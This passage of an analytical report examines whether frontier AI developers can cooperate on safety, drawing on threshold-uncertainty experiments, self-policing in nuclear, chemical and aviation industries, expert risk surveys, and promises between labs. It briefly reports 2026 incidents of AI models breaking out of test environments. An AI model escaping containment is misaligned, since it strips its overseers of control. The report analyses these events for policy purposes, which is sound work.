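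Later experiments tested how precisely players need to know the threshold. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted a level of uncertainty below which cooperation succeeds and above which it fails. The payoffs indicate roughly where that level should be. If the threshold lies within a range of *w* chips, one more chip is worth 15/*w* + 0.05 euros to the student who buys it, which exceeds the €1 price of an expensive chip only if *w* is below about 16. Hurlstone and colleagues report that no group avoided disaster when the range was 20 chips wide (140 to 160), but four groups in ten did when it was 10 chips wide (145 to 155).

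Hurlstone and colleagues then ran a longer game with 240 people at an Australian university. Groups of six played for ten rounds, could see what everyone had given, and made new pledges halfway through. When players knew that the threshold was $120, groups gave $119 on average and 90% of them avoided disaster. When the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240, they gave $101 on average, which left them with a 42% chance of avoiding disaster.

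Uncertainty therefore did less harm in the Australian game than in the German one, although the success rates exaggerate the difference. This is because every dollar gave some protection in the Australian game, while the first 100 chips gave none in the German one. Contributions, which are a fairer comparison, fell by about 15% in the Australian game and by about half in the German one.

In some of the Australian groups, players learned halfway through that the threshold was between $108 and $132. These groups gave more than those that remained uncertain. Their average chance of avoiding disaster was 61%, which was higher than in the uncertain groups, but not significantly so in statistical terms. Each player needed to give only $22 in total for the group to be certain of avoiding disaster, compared with $20 for a fair share of the expected threshold, but only two groups in ten gave enough.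 Narrowing the range only to between $84 and $156 made little difference.

The ability to react to rivals may explain why these findings seem to conflict with *Racing to Ruin*, where firms stop despite not knowing where the danger point is. Those firms can respond to each other immediately, whereas the German students chose only once and so could not react. The Australian players could react between rounds, and uncertainty did less damage. This fits the theory, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

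AI companies are even less certain than these players, who knew that every value in the range was equally likely. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* summarises mixed evidence on the effect of not knowing the probabilities. Some studies found that groups did worse, while others found no significant effect.

Barrett and Dannenberg recommend that countries stop relying on fear of crossing the threshold and create their own incentives to cooperate. Their main example is the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that protects the ozone layer and restricts trade with countries that do not take part. If enough countries join, the others have a reason to join too, even if no one knows how much damage the ozone layer can withstand. AI companies could similarly agree to stop at a specific test result and penalize any company that goes past it. They would have to choose the result without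 knowing where the real danger begins, but each company could tell whether the others had kept to the agreement.

### From small stakes to company boards

The participants in these experiments were students, university staff and people recruited online, and none of the experiments studied company directors. The prize in the AI race was worth £2, and a setback cost players part of a bonus, never their own money. It is hard to know which way these small stakes bias the results, because players lost little by gambling recklessly but also little by being generous to a rival. The finding that people chose Unsafe 56% of the time therefore cannot be used to estimate how often a company would cut corners.

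Players in the AI race were also anonymous and could not talk to each other. The heads of AI companies know one another, can talk in private, and may lose staff or customers if they are caught breaking a promise. This should make cooperation easier than in the experiment. But they also face pressures that the players did not, since they answer to investors and may lose their jobs if the company falls behind.

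The fixed rules probably made cooperation easier than it would be for companies. In the AI race, each player's screen showed the rival's last move and the exact risk that both had built up, so no player could cheat in secret or mistake a careful rival for a careless one. Companies have to estimate their own risk and often cannot see what their rivals are doing. But companies can try to change their payoffs, as Askell and colleagues propose, which the players could not do.

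Differences between versions of the same experiment are more likely to apply to companies than the overall level of cooperation is, because the stakes and degree of anonymity were the same in each version. The best supported difference is the effect of an uncertain threshold, which was large in Germany and appeared again in a different game in Australia. Its size is less certain, since it was smaller in the repeated game, which is closer to how companies deal with one another. The evidence that players copy an unsafe rival is weaker, as it comes from an unplanned analysis of one set of players. Such copying is still plausible among companies, because people also often copy each other's last move in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments.

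## What nuclear power, chemicals and aviation show about industry self-policing

Companies in several dangerous industries have tried to change their own payoffs by policing one another's safety, with very different results.

### Nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island. The accident hurt every American nuclear operator, because the public and regulators turned against the whole industry, which then barely grew for three decades. Operators realised that they were "hostages of each other", a phrase Trout takes from a history of the industry. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police safety at all their plants.

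The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies and described how it worked in about 2010. INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, sending a team of about 20 people for two weeks. Around a third were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from the industry. INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 operators and told them every site's grade. An executive whose site received a 4 had to explain why at the meeting, and a 5 meant a shutdown. The public never saw the grades. Secrecy gives operators less reason to hide problems, but it also stops outsiders from checking the inspectors' work.

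Bad grades also cost operators money, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insures their plants against damage and lost output, charges less for sites with top grades. The operators own the insurer together. An operator that left INPO would probably lose its cover, and none had ever left. In terms of the payoff table, inspection gives each operator reason to trust the others, and the insurance makes defecting less profitable.

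INPO is a private body, but it can take serious problems to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In December 1984, its inspectors began reporting widespread failings at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy INPO, and INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. The process took more than three years, even with a regulator's help.

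*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the United States has had no nuclear accident since 1979. This is weaker evidence that INPO works than it sounds, because serious accidents are rare anyway. About 95 reactors running for 47 years is roughly 4,500 reactor-years. Even if the true rate were one accident per 1,500 reactor-years, or one every 16 years across the country, there would be a 5% chance of no accidents in that time.

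More frequent events, such as unexpected shutdowns, give better evidence. Camacho cites 1998 modelling from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. In 2025, the NRC placed five of 95 reactors in the second of its five performance categories, which brings extra inspections (Davies, 2026, *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance*). But it is hard to say how much of this record is due to INPO, because every American operator belongs to it, leaving no outsiders for comparison, and government oversight became stricter after Three Mile Island.

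INPO's influence over the industry may be weakening. By April 2026, only one of nine companies in a government programme to build new kinds of reactor had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. INPO had begun talks or signed confidentiality agreements with twelve other companies, but some start-ups thought it was too early to commit. The NRC also planned to inspect plants less often, which its chair justified by citing the industry's own safety culture. If INPO is effective partly because the NRC backs it, the NRC could weaken both organisations by relying more on INPO.

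### Chemical companies write a code but do not enforce it

In 1984, a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The chemical industry responded with Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that began in Canada in 1985. The main American trade association adopted it in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Like nuclear operators, chemical companies had a shared reputation to protect, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another.

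*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes a scheme with few means of enforcement. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices but did not say how far a company had to cut its pollution. Each company assessed its own progress, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

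Such a scheme invites free riding. Suppose a company could spend $5 million to cut pollution, and the resulting improvement in the industry's reputation would be worth $50 million. If 160 members share this benefit equally, the company gets back about $0.3 million and will not spend the money. A large company that receives 15% of the benefit gets back $7.5 million, so it will. A heavy polluter can also join, do little, and look as responsible as the other members.

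King and Lenox found that both kinds of company joined. Members tended to be large and well known, but they also polluted more than other companies in the same lines of business. To find out whether membership made companies cleaner, King and Lenox used the US government's register of toxic emissions for 1987 to 1996, which covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production.

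In King and Lenox's main analysis, members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members. When they allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that the scheme had not made members improve faster, but were cautious about saying it had slowed them down. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so the association could have pointed to cleaner members even if the scheme had achieved nothing.

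The second analysis depends on the few companies that joined or left during the study. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to solve this problem with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They looked for influences on a company's decision to join that would not directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying. For example, local pressure on a company's plant in New Jersey might make the company more likely to join, but should not by itself change what its plant in Louisiana emits. The method assumes that a company's plants do not share cheaper ways of cutting pollution with each other.

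They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the scheme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so this equaled losing nearly four years of progress. The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and mostly found no difference, though some analyses of air pollution per employee showed increases of 7% to 9%. Neither version found that the scheme made the average member cleaner.

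These studies cover only the early form of Responsible Care. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* explains that the association began to require certification by independent auditors in 2005. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) says that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits and that members have cut sulphur oxide emissions by 45% since 2017, but hazardous air pollutants rose by 2%. Without figures for non-members, it is impossible to tell whether the scheme caused either change.

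### Airlines report their mistakes

In September 2026, OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company was working with Anthropic and Google on safety and cited airlines as a precedent (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). Airlines share reports of near misses, equipment faults and human errors so that each can learn from the others' mistakes.

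People report their own mistakes only if doing so is safe. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can send confidential reports to the space agency NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes identifying details before it shares its findings. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates them, generally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days. Accidents and crimes do not qualify for this protection.

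European governments also make some reporting compulsory. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) suggests the EU's 2014 law on aviation incidents as one model for AI. Under that law, staff must report events that could endanger an aircraft, usually within 72 hours. Airlines pass the reports on to national authorities, which share them through a European database. Employers may not punish staff for what they report, except in cases such as wilful misconduct. Regulators can protect the person who reports, compel a reluctant airline to take part, and order every airline to fix a fault, which airlines could not easily do for themselves.

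According to the commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill, major airline accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, although the number of flights had grown at least tenfold. That means the accident rate per flight fell by about 97% or more. Incident reporting can't explain the whole drop, because aircraft, navigation and training also improved, and NASA's reporting system began only in 1976.

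Letting companies do some of the regulator's work also has dangers. The commission praised the FAA for letting manufacturers' employees approve some technical data on its behalf. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, congressional investigators found that the FAA had delegated too much to Boeing.

AI companies have many incidents to report. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI disclosed six in September 2026 and introduced a new process for reporting safety issues internally. Later that month, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. An airline-style system would need a neutral body to receive such reports and identify those that matter to other developers.

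### Which of the same conditions AI developers share

Six features help to explain why these schemes turned out so differently:

| Feature | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies, 1990s | Airlines | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An accident at one hurts all | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Others can observe conduct | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Partly |
| Penalties for falling short | Yes | Hardly any | Yes | Few |
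| A regulator backs the scheme | Yes | No | Yes | Not in the US |
| Few members | 26 | About 180 | No | Yes |
| Little direct competition | Yes | No | No | No |

Three industries cannot show which of these features matter most. Nuclear operators had all six, so their success could be due to any combination of them. The cases are also famous, and researchers are less likely to study schemes that failed quietly. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* warns against generalizing from a single case. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that researchers on AI safety regulation often draw on the same few industries, including nuclear power, aviation, medicines and finance, so agreement among these researchers adds little evidence.

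No accident has yet affected the AI industry as Three Mile Island affected nuclear power, and the prospect of shared losses may not be enough to make AI companies police themselves. Trout points out that from 1975, American nuclear operators had to help pay for one another's largest accidents, but only after an accident happened. They set up effective self-policing only after Three Mile Island.

A shared reputation can also encourage concealment. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both began to emerge, and other operators pressed them to settle. In the oil industry, the American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards while lobbying against regulation. One industry representative told the Deepwater Horizon commission that the institute's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator". AI companies could face the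 same temptation if the body that set their safety standards also lobbied on their behalf.

Outsiders can test released AI models but see much less of a company's internal work. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* adds that AI capabilities change quickly and that people disagree more about what to measure in AI than in aviation or medicine. AI also has no equivalent of the public emissions register that let researchers discover that Responsible Care was not working.

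**Sanctions.** No industry body has leverage over AI developers like the leverage INPO has over nuclear operators through insurance. Trout proposes that governments require developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through an insurer they own together, which could then inspect them. But if disciplining a developer took as long as INPO took to deal with Peach Bottom, the developer could release several new models in the meantime.

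The best evidence that industry self-policing works better with a regulator behind it comes from offshore oil, where many of the same companies work under different governments. Between 2004 and 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones. The US commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill attributed the gap to differences in safety culture and regulation. Frontier AI developers in the United States do not need a licence to train or release a model. Most of them belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that, as Lawfare points out, has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has proposed a standards body that would work under government supervision. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) discusses his plan.

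Frontier AI developers are fewer than nuclear operators, so it should be easier to notice and punish a company that cheats. But xAI has stayed out of the Frontier Model Forum, and new developers may be as reluctant to join as the nuclear start-ups are.

AI developers differ most from nuclear operators in how much they compete. Government regulation limited competition between electricity companies, so an operator lost little by helping another. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes how Exelon let one of its experts spend a week advising a plant owned by Entergy, a competitor. An AI company that lent a rival one of its best safety researchers might also give away knowledge of how to build a better model.

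Airlines show that close competitors can share safety information if it gives away little of commercial value. A report of a faulty engine part does not help a rival win passengers, but a report that an AI model has broken out of a test environment may reveal how capable the model is. Because there are so few AI developers, removing the company's name might not hide where the report came from.

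## How far developers disagree about the risk, and what that does to cooperation

AI developers differ widely in their estimates of the risk of a disaster that has not happened, and they have to rely on those estimates when deciding whether to cooperate. Nuclear operators, by contrast, began to police one another after an accident they had all seen.

### How a belief changes the game

Suppose two companies each get 10 if both are careful. If both race, each gets 11, or nothing if there is a disaster. A company that puts the chance of disaster at 20% values racing at 0.8 × 11, or 8.8, so it wants a pact. A company that puts it at 1% values racing at 10.89, so it does not want a pact and thinks it is in a Deadlock.

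The two options are equally good when the chance of disaster is one in eleven, or about 9%. Disagreement therefore blocks a pact only if the companies' estimates fall on opposite sides of that figure. A company that puts the risk at 10% and one that puts it at 50% both want the pact.

Companies can sometimes still agree to a pact when only one of them expects to gain from it, because that company can pay the other to join. The worried company expects to gain 1.2 from a pact, while the sceptical one expects to lose 0.89. If the first paid the second 1, both would expect to be better off. But if the worried company put the risk at 12%, it would expect to gain only 0.32, which is too little to cover the other's loss.

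A company that thinks the risk is high will want a pact only if it also thinks racing adds enough to the danger. If it thinks there is a 50% chance of disaster whatever the companies do, mutual care is worth 5 and racing is worth 5.5, so it would rather race.

A company also needs to know how dangerous its rival thinks AI is. A rival that publicly dismisses the danger seems less likely to honor a pact, which gives a worried company a reason to keep racing.

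### One optimist can be enough

Companies that care only about the common good can still release a dangerous system if each relies on its own judgement. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose five companies each have an independent 10% chance of judging a dangerous system safe. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one releases it is 41%. For *N* companies with an error rate of *p*, this chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

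In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each agent estimates the value of an action with a random error. The estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, but the most optimistic agent decides whether the action happens. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single agent would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. With five agents, at least one would do so 58% of the time.

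The same arithmetic applies to an agreement that every company must sign. If each of five companies has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good agreement, the agreement has a 41% chance of failing.

AI companies' errors are probably not independent, because they hire from one another and use similar tests. If all five made exactly the same mistakes, the chance of a wrong release would be only 10%. But competition could make the curse worse, because once one company has released its system, the others have less reason to hold back.

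Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents share their evidence, defer to one another or demand a higher standard before acting alone. In one of their examples, an agent should act only if it estimates the action's value at above 0.54 when there are two agents, and above 1 when there are four. An AI company could apply this by asking why its rivals had held back a similar system.

The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not clearly favour conformity, and Bostrom and colleagues concede this. One of their own examples is hard to judge. In 1939, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could produce an enormous explosion and at first decided to tell nobody. After war broke out, he feared that Germany was building a bomb and told colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that the German threat had been smaller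 than it seemed.

### Racing because rivals seem less careful

A company may also race because it fears what a less careful rival would do. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) models this "saviour" problem for two players who could each deploy human-level AI. Tan mainly has the United States and China in mind, but the same reasoning can apply to companies.

The first to deploy pays a cost *I* and wins a prize *V* if its AI is safe. If the AI is unsafe, both players lose *D*. When they are equally likely to build a safe AI, *D* has no effect on whether a player would rather go first or second, because the disaster would hurt it equally either way. But if a player thinks its own AI has a higher chance of being safe (π<sub>self</sub>) than its rival's (π<sub>rival</sub>), its gain from going first instead of second is

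π<sub>self</sub>*V* − *I* + *D*(π<sub>self</sub> − π<sub>rival</sub>)

Suppose the prize is 100, the cost is 60 and each company would lose 200 in a disaster. If a company gives both AIs a 50% chance of being safe, going first is worth 10 less than going second, so it waits. If it gives its rival's AI only a 40% chance, it expects going first to lower the risk of disaster by 10 percentage points. That reduction is worth 20, which makes going first worth 10 more than going second. If each company would lose 1,000 in a disaster, the same reduction is worth 100. A company that thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's therefore wants to go first more strongly the more it fears disaster. Both companies can believe that their own AI is the safer one, although at most one of them is right.

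Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of AI leaders. Amodei has argued that Anthropic must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, and Elon Musk presented xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google.

Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work, because they leave the payoffs unchanged. But Tan assumes in the model that if one player waits, the other will deploy. In the example with a loss of 200, going first is worth −110 and going second is worth −120, while a pact not to deploy would be worth 0 if both kept it. If each company is equally likely to come first when both race, this is an assurance game with a trust threshold of only about 4%, so a company that accepted these payoffs should be eager for a pact if it saw even a small chance that its rival would keep it.

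### Misjudging how close a rival is

Companies can also disagree about who is ahead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which the team with the highest score always wins. They use "decisiveness" to mean how much a lead affects the chance of winning. A competitor whose score is 0.2 higher has a 55% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and a 98% chance when it is 20.

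More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety improves the chance of winning by more. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that letting competitors know one another's capabilities, rather than only their own, makes a race more dangerous only when it is highly decisive. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about openness therefore matters less if luck plays a large part in who builds the next leading model.

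A competitor that overestimates its rival may take unnecessary risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the American atomic bomb project, which put speed ahead of safety partly because the government did not know how much progress Germany had made. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, later said he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build a bomb.

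### What surveys of experts have found

The best-known survey of AI researchers, from 2023, went to people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. About 15% of those invited replied, or 2,778 people. One question was how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares their answers with those of an audience at Harvard University. The table also includes a 2026 expert panel from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

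| Who answered | Event | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 40–60% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 10% |

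The researchers' average was 16.2%, far above their median, because a minority gave very high figures. Averages also varied with the wording of the question, from 9% to 19.4% across similar questions in the same survey, according to EA Crux Project's *Expert Opinion*.

It is unclear how well the respondents represent the field. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, which probably explains much of its pessimism. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards alarm. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader replies that misunderstandings of the method have made the survey seem less reliable than it is. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

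A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open-ended question about what worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that existential threats were not the main answer. This is consistent with the 2023 survey, because a researcher can worry most about a likely harm, such as disinformation, and still put the chance of extinction at 5%.

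The 2026 panel's median estimate of the risk was 2% or 10%, depending on the expected speed of progress. These figures lie on either side of the 9% break-even point in the earlier example, so two companies could disagree about a pact solely because they expect AI to improve at different speeds. The comparison is rough, because the panel estimated the chance of a disaster at any time this century, not one caused by a particular race.

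### Why experts disagree

Some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many machine learning experts had little exposure to the main concepts of AI safety. If ignorance makes people less worried, Askell and colleagues' proposal to correct misconceptions could help. But people who are already worried are more likely to read about safety, so a link between familiarity and worry does not show that learning more would change a sceptic's mind.

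A forecasting tournament gives a reason to doubt that debate will resolve such disagreements. In it, 169 specialists and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of predicting political and economic events) debated for four months, with a financial incentive to persuade one another. At the end, the median specialist still put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%.

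The 2026 panel agreed that faster progress was more dangerous because it gave society less time to adapt. Its members disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a disaster killed a tenth of humanity. Better tests of AI models would not settle this disagreement, because it is as much about politics as about technology.

### What people at the leading companies say

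*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists several AI leaders' estimates of the risk. In September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, more figures appeared in articles such as CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) and The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites a report of a much higher figure.

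| Person and company | Date | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | By August 2025 | 10–25%, "doom" | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Elon Musk, xAI | By August 2025 | 10–30%, "doom" | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Yann LeCun, then at Meta | By August 2025 | Under 0.01%, "doom" | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 10%, all humans killed within a decade | CBS News |
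| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | September 2026 | At least 10%, extinction | The Jerusalem Post |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | September 2026 | 70%, extinction within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Klainerman |

These estimates are hard to compare. "Doom" can mean extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and some of the figures have no time limit. Williams's estimate, unlike Hubinger's, assumes that nobody intervenes. Someone who put the risk at 70% without intervention and 4% with it, and thought intervention 90% likely, would put the overall risk at about 11%. For a company considering a pact, the more useful figures are the risk if everyone races and the risk if everyone slows down, but few people state both.

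Common Dreams reported that Hubinger also said the risk from current models was low. A company can therefore believe that AI may kill everyone and still see little danger in releasing its current model.

Other senior figures have expressed concern without giving a number. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement with Amodei that called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing "at all costs" seemed absurd given the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Shengjia Zhao, who became chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence lab in 2025, warned in July 2026 of "unprecedented social and safety risks". Meta's scientists have therefore taken very different positions, and one person's estimate is a poor guide to what a company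 will do.

The list of risk estimates in *The AI Risk Spectrum* includes nobody from a Chinese developer. American companies that want a pact with Chinese rivals have even less evidence of those rivals' views than of one another's, but a lack of public estimates does not mean Chinese developers think the risk is small.

### Whether the fear is sincere

When a company warns of disaster, its rivals have to decide whether the warning is sincere. Some critics think such warnings serve the leading companies by making their products seem powerful and encouraging rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow. In 2023, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of seeking such rules. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that estimates such as Hubinger's sound scientific but have no data behind them.

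People who are optimistic about the risk also have commercial interests. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, urged developers to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), and Nvidia sells the chips they would need to do so. When LeCun made his accusation, Meta was giving away the weights of its AI models and stood to lose from rules against doing so. A company that is behind also has a reason to play down the danger, because a pause could keep it behind.

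A warning is more convincing when the speaker gives something up. Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic, and Anthropic's delay in training its next model gave its rivals time to gain on it. The warning of human extinction in Anthropic's share prospectus is weaker evidence, since companies list remote risks to protect themselves from lawsuits. Coxon denied that the fear was a marketing stunt and wrote that many executives understate it to the press, as quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).

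A company's leaders can sincerely fear AI and still race to build it. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei have all continued to develop more capable AI since signing the 2023 statement. They might have signed for show, but a sincere leader could also keep developing AI because they are in a prisoner's dilemma, or because they believe a rival would be more reckless.

### Whether the incidents of 2026 narrowed the gap

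There is little evidence that AI models' escapes from test environments in 2026 brought sceptics and pessimists closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey closed on 10 June, before most of the incidents became public. A survey of national security leaders, described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, also closed too early to measure their effect, though its lead author expected that the incidents would have changed the results. In that survey, 61% already thought the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to pursue American leadership in AI.

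*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In an earlier survey reported by Tech Brew (2025), four in ten said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% wanted to push ahead. The surveys' questions differed too much to show whether opinion had changed.

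Some of the people who sounded more alarmed in September 2026 had been worried for years. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists an earlier risk estimate of 46% from Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback. In September, he saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Less than a week later, Huang argued against slowing down.

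The same incident can support both sides. If a model breaks out of a test and does little damage, a pessimist may conclude that developers are losing control, while an optimist may conclude that there will be time to fix such problems before they become serious. Tan predicts that even a limited disaster would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. That seems too strong if the disaster changes companies' beliefs about the risk. In the example at the start, a company that raised its estimate from 1% to 10% would begin to want a pact.

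### Whether agreement on risk brings agreement on remedies

Even people who share a fear of AI disagree about what to do. Coxon resigned, while Hubinger stayed at Anthropic to work on alignment. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier companies, asked the American government to support the development of tools for controlling the pace of AI, but did not call for an immediate slowdown. John Schulman, who signed it, also wanted companies to start designing such tools before the government got involved.

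Companies may also prefer remedies that would burden their rivals more. Suppose two companies each expect a payoff of 5 from racing. A limit on computing power would be worth 9 to the company with fewer chips and 6 to the one with more. Compulsory outside testing before release would be worth 6 to the first company and 9 to the second, which already has a large testing team. Both companies would prefer either rule to racing, but if each holds out for the rule it prefers, they will race. A government that imposed either rule would leave both better off.

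## Trust between developers: promises, information sharing and joint testing

A company that wants a safety agreement has to judge whether its rivals would keep it. Their statements about risk are weak evidence, so the company also has to look at their behavior. Since 2018, frontier developers have made many safety promises, shared some information and tested one another's models. They have also sued one another and accused one another of theft.

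### When a kept promise is evidence

Keeping a promise shows that a company is trustworthy only if breaking it would have been tempting. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is reliable and always keeps its promises. If the rival is an opportunist instead, it keeps every cheap promise but only 20% of expensive ones. The company can then update its beliefs as follows:

| What the company sees | Chance that the rival is reliable | Chance that it will keep the next expensive promise |
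|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 60% |
| The rival keeps a cheap promise | 50% | 60% |
| The rival keeps an expensive promise | 83% | 87% |
| The rival breaks an expensive promise | 0% | 20% |

With a trust threshold of two thirds, as in the earlier assurance game, the company would cooperate only after seeing its rival keep an expensive promise.

Outsiders often can't tell how much a developer gave up to keep a promise. A developer that promises to hold back dangerous models and then releases every model on schedule may have kept its word only because none of them was dangerous.

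### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI planned to settle the details case by case, but suggested that the promise might apply if the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

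OpenAI's promise to help a careful rival could make a race safer if rivals believed it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader cuts its precautions because the runner-up would rather win than let the leader succeed. A runner-up that would help a careful leader has little enmity toward it, so the leader can keep its precautions. But the promise could also encourage haste, because a rival would receive help only if it got close to AGI before OpenAI did.

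OpenAI has promised to stop competing with a rival that is careful enough and close enough to building AGI, but it decides for itself whether a rival meets those conditions. If OpenAI kept competing, the rival could not easily tell whether the company had broken its promise or just thought the conditions had not been met.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cites the clause as one way the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. But OpenAI left the promise out of a new set of principles in April 2026, according to Euronews (2026), although the charter was still on its website in June. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company had also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit business. The promise required almost no sacrifice from OpenAI in 2018, when AGI seemed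 distant, but it requires more as AGI gets closer. That OpenAI left it in place for eight years is therefore little evidence of whether the company would have honoured it.

### How well companies kept their promises to governments

In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and protect their model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy).

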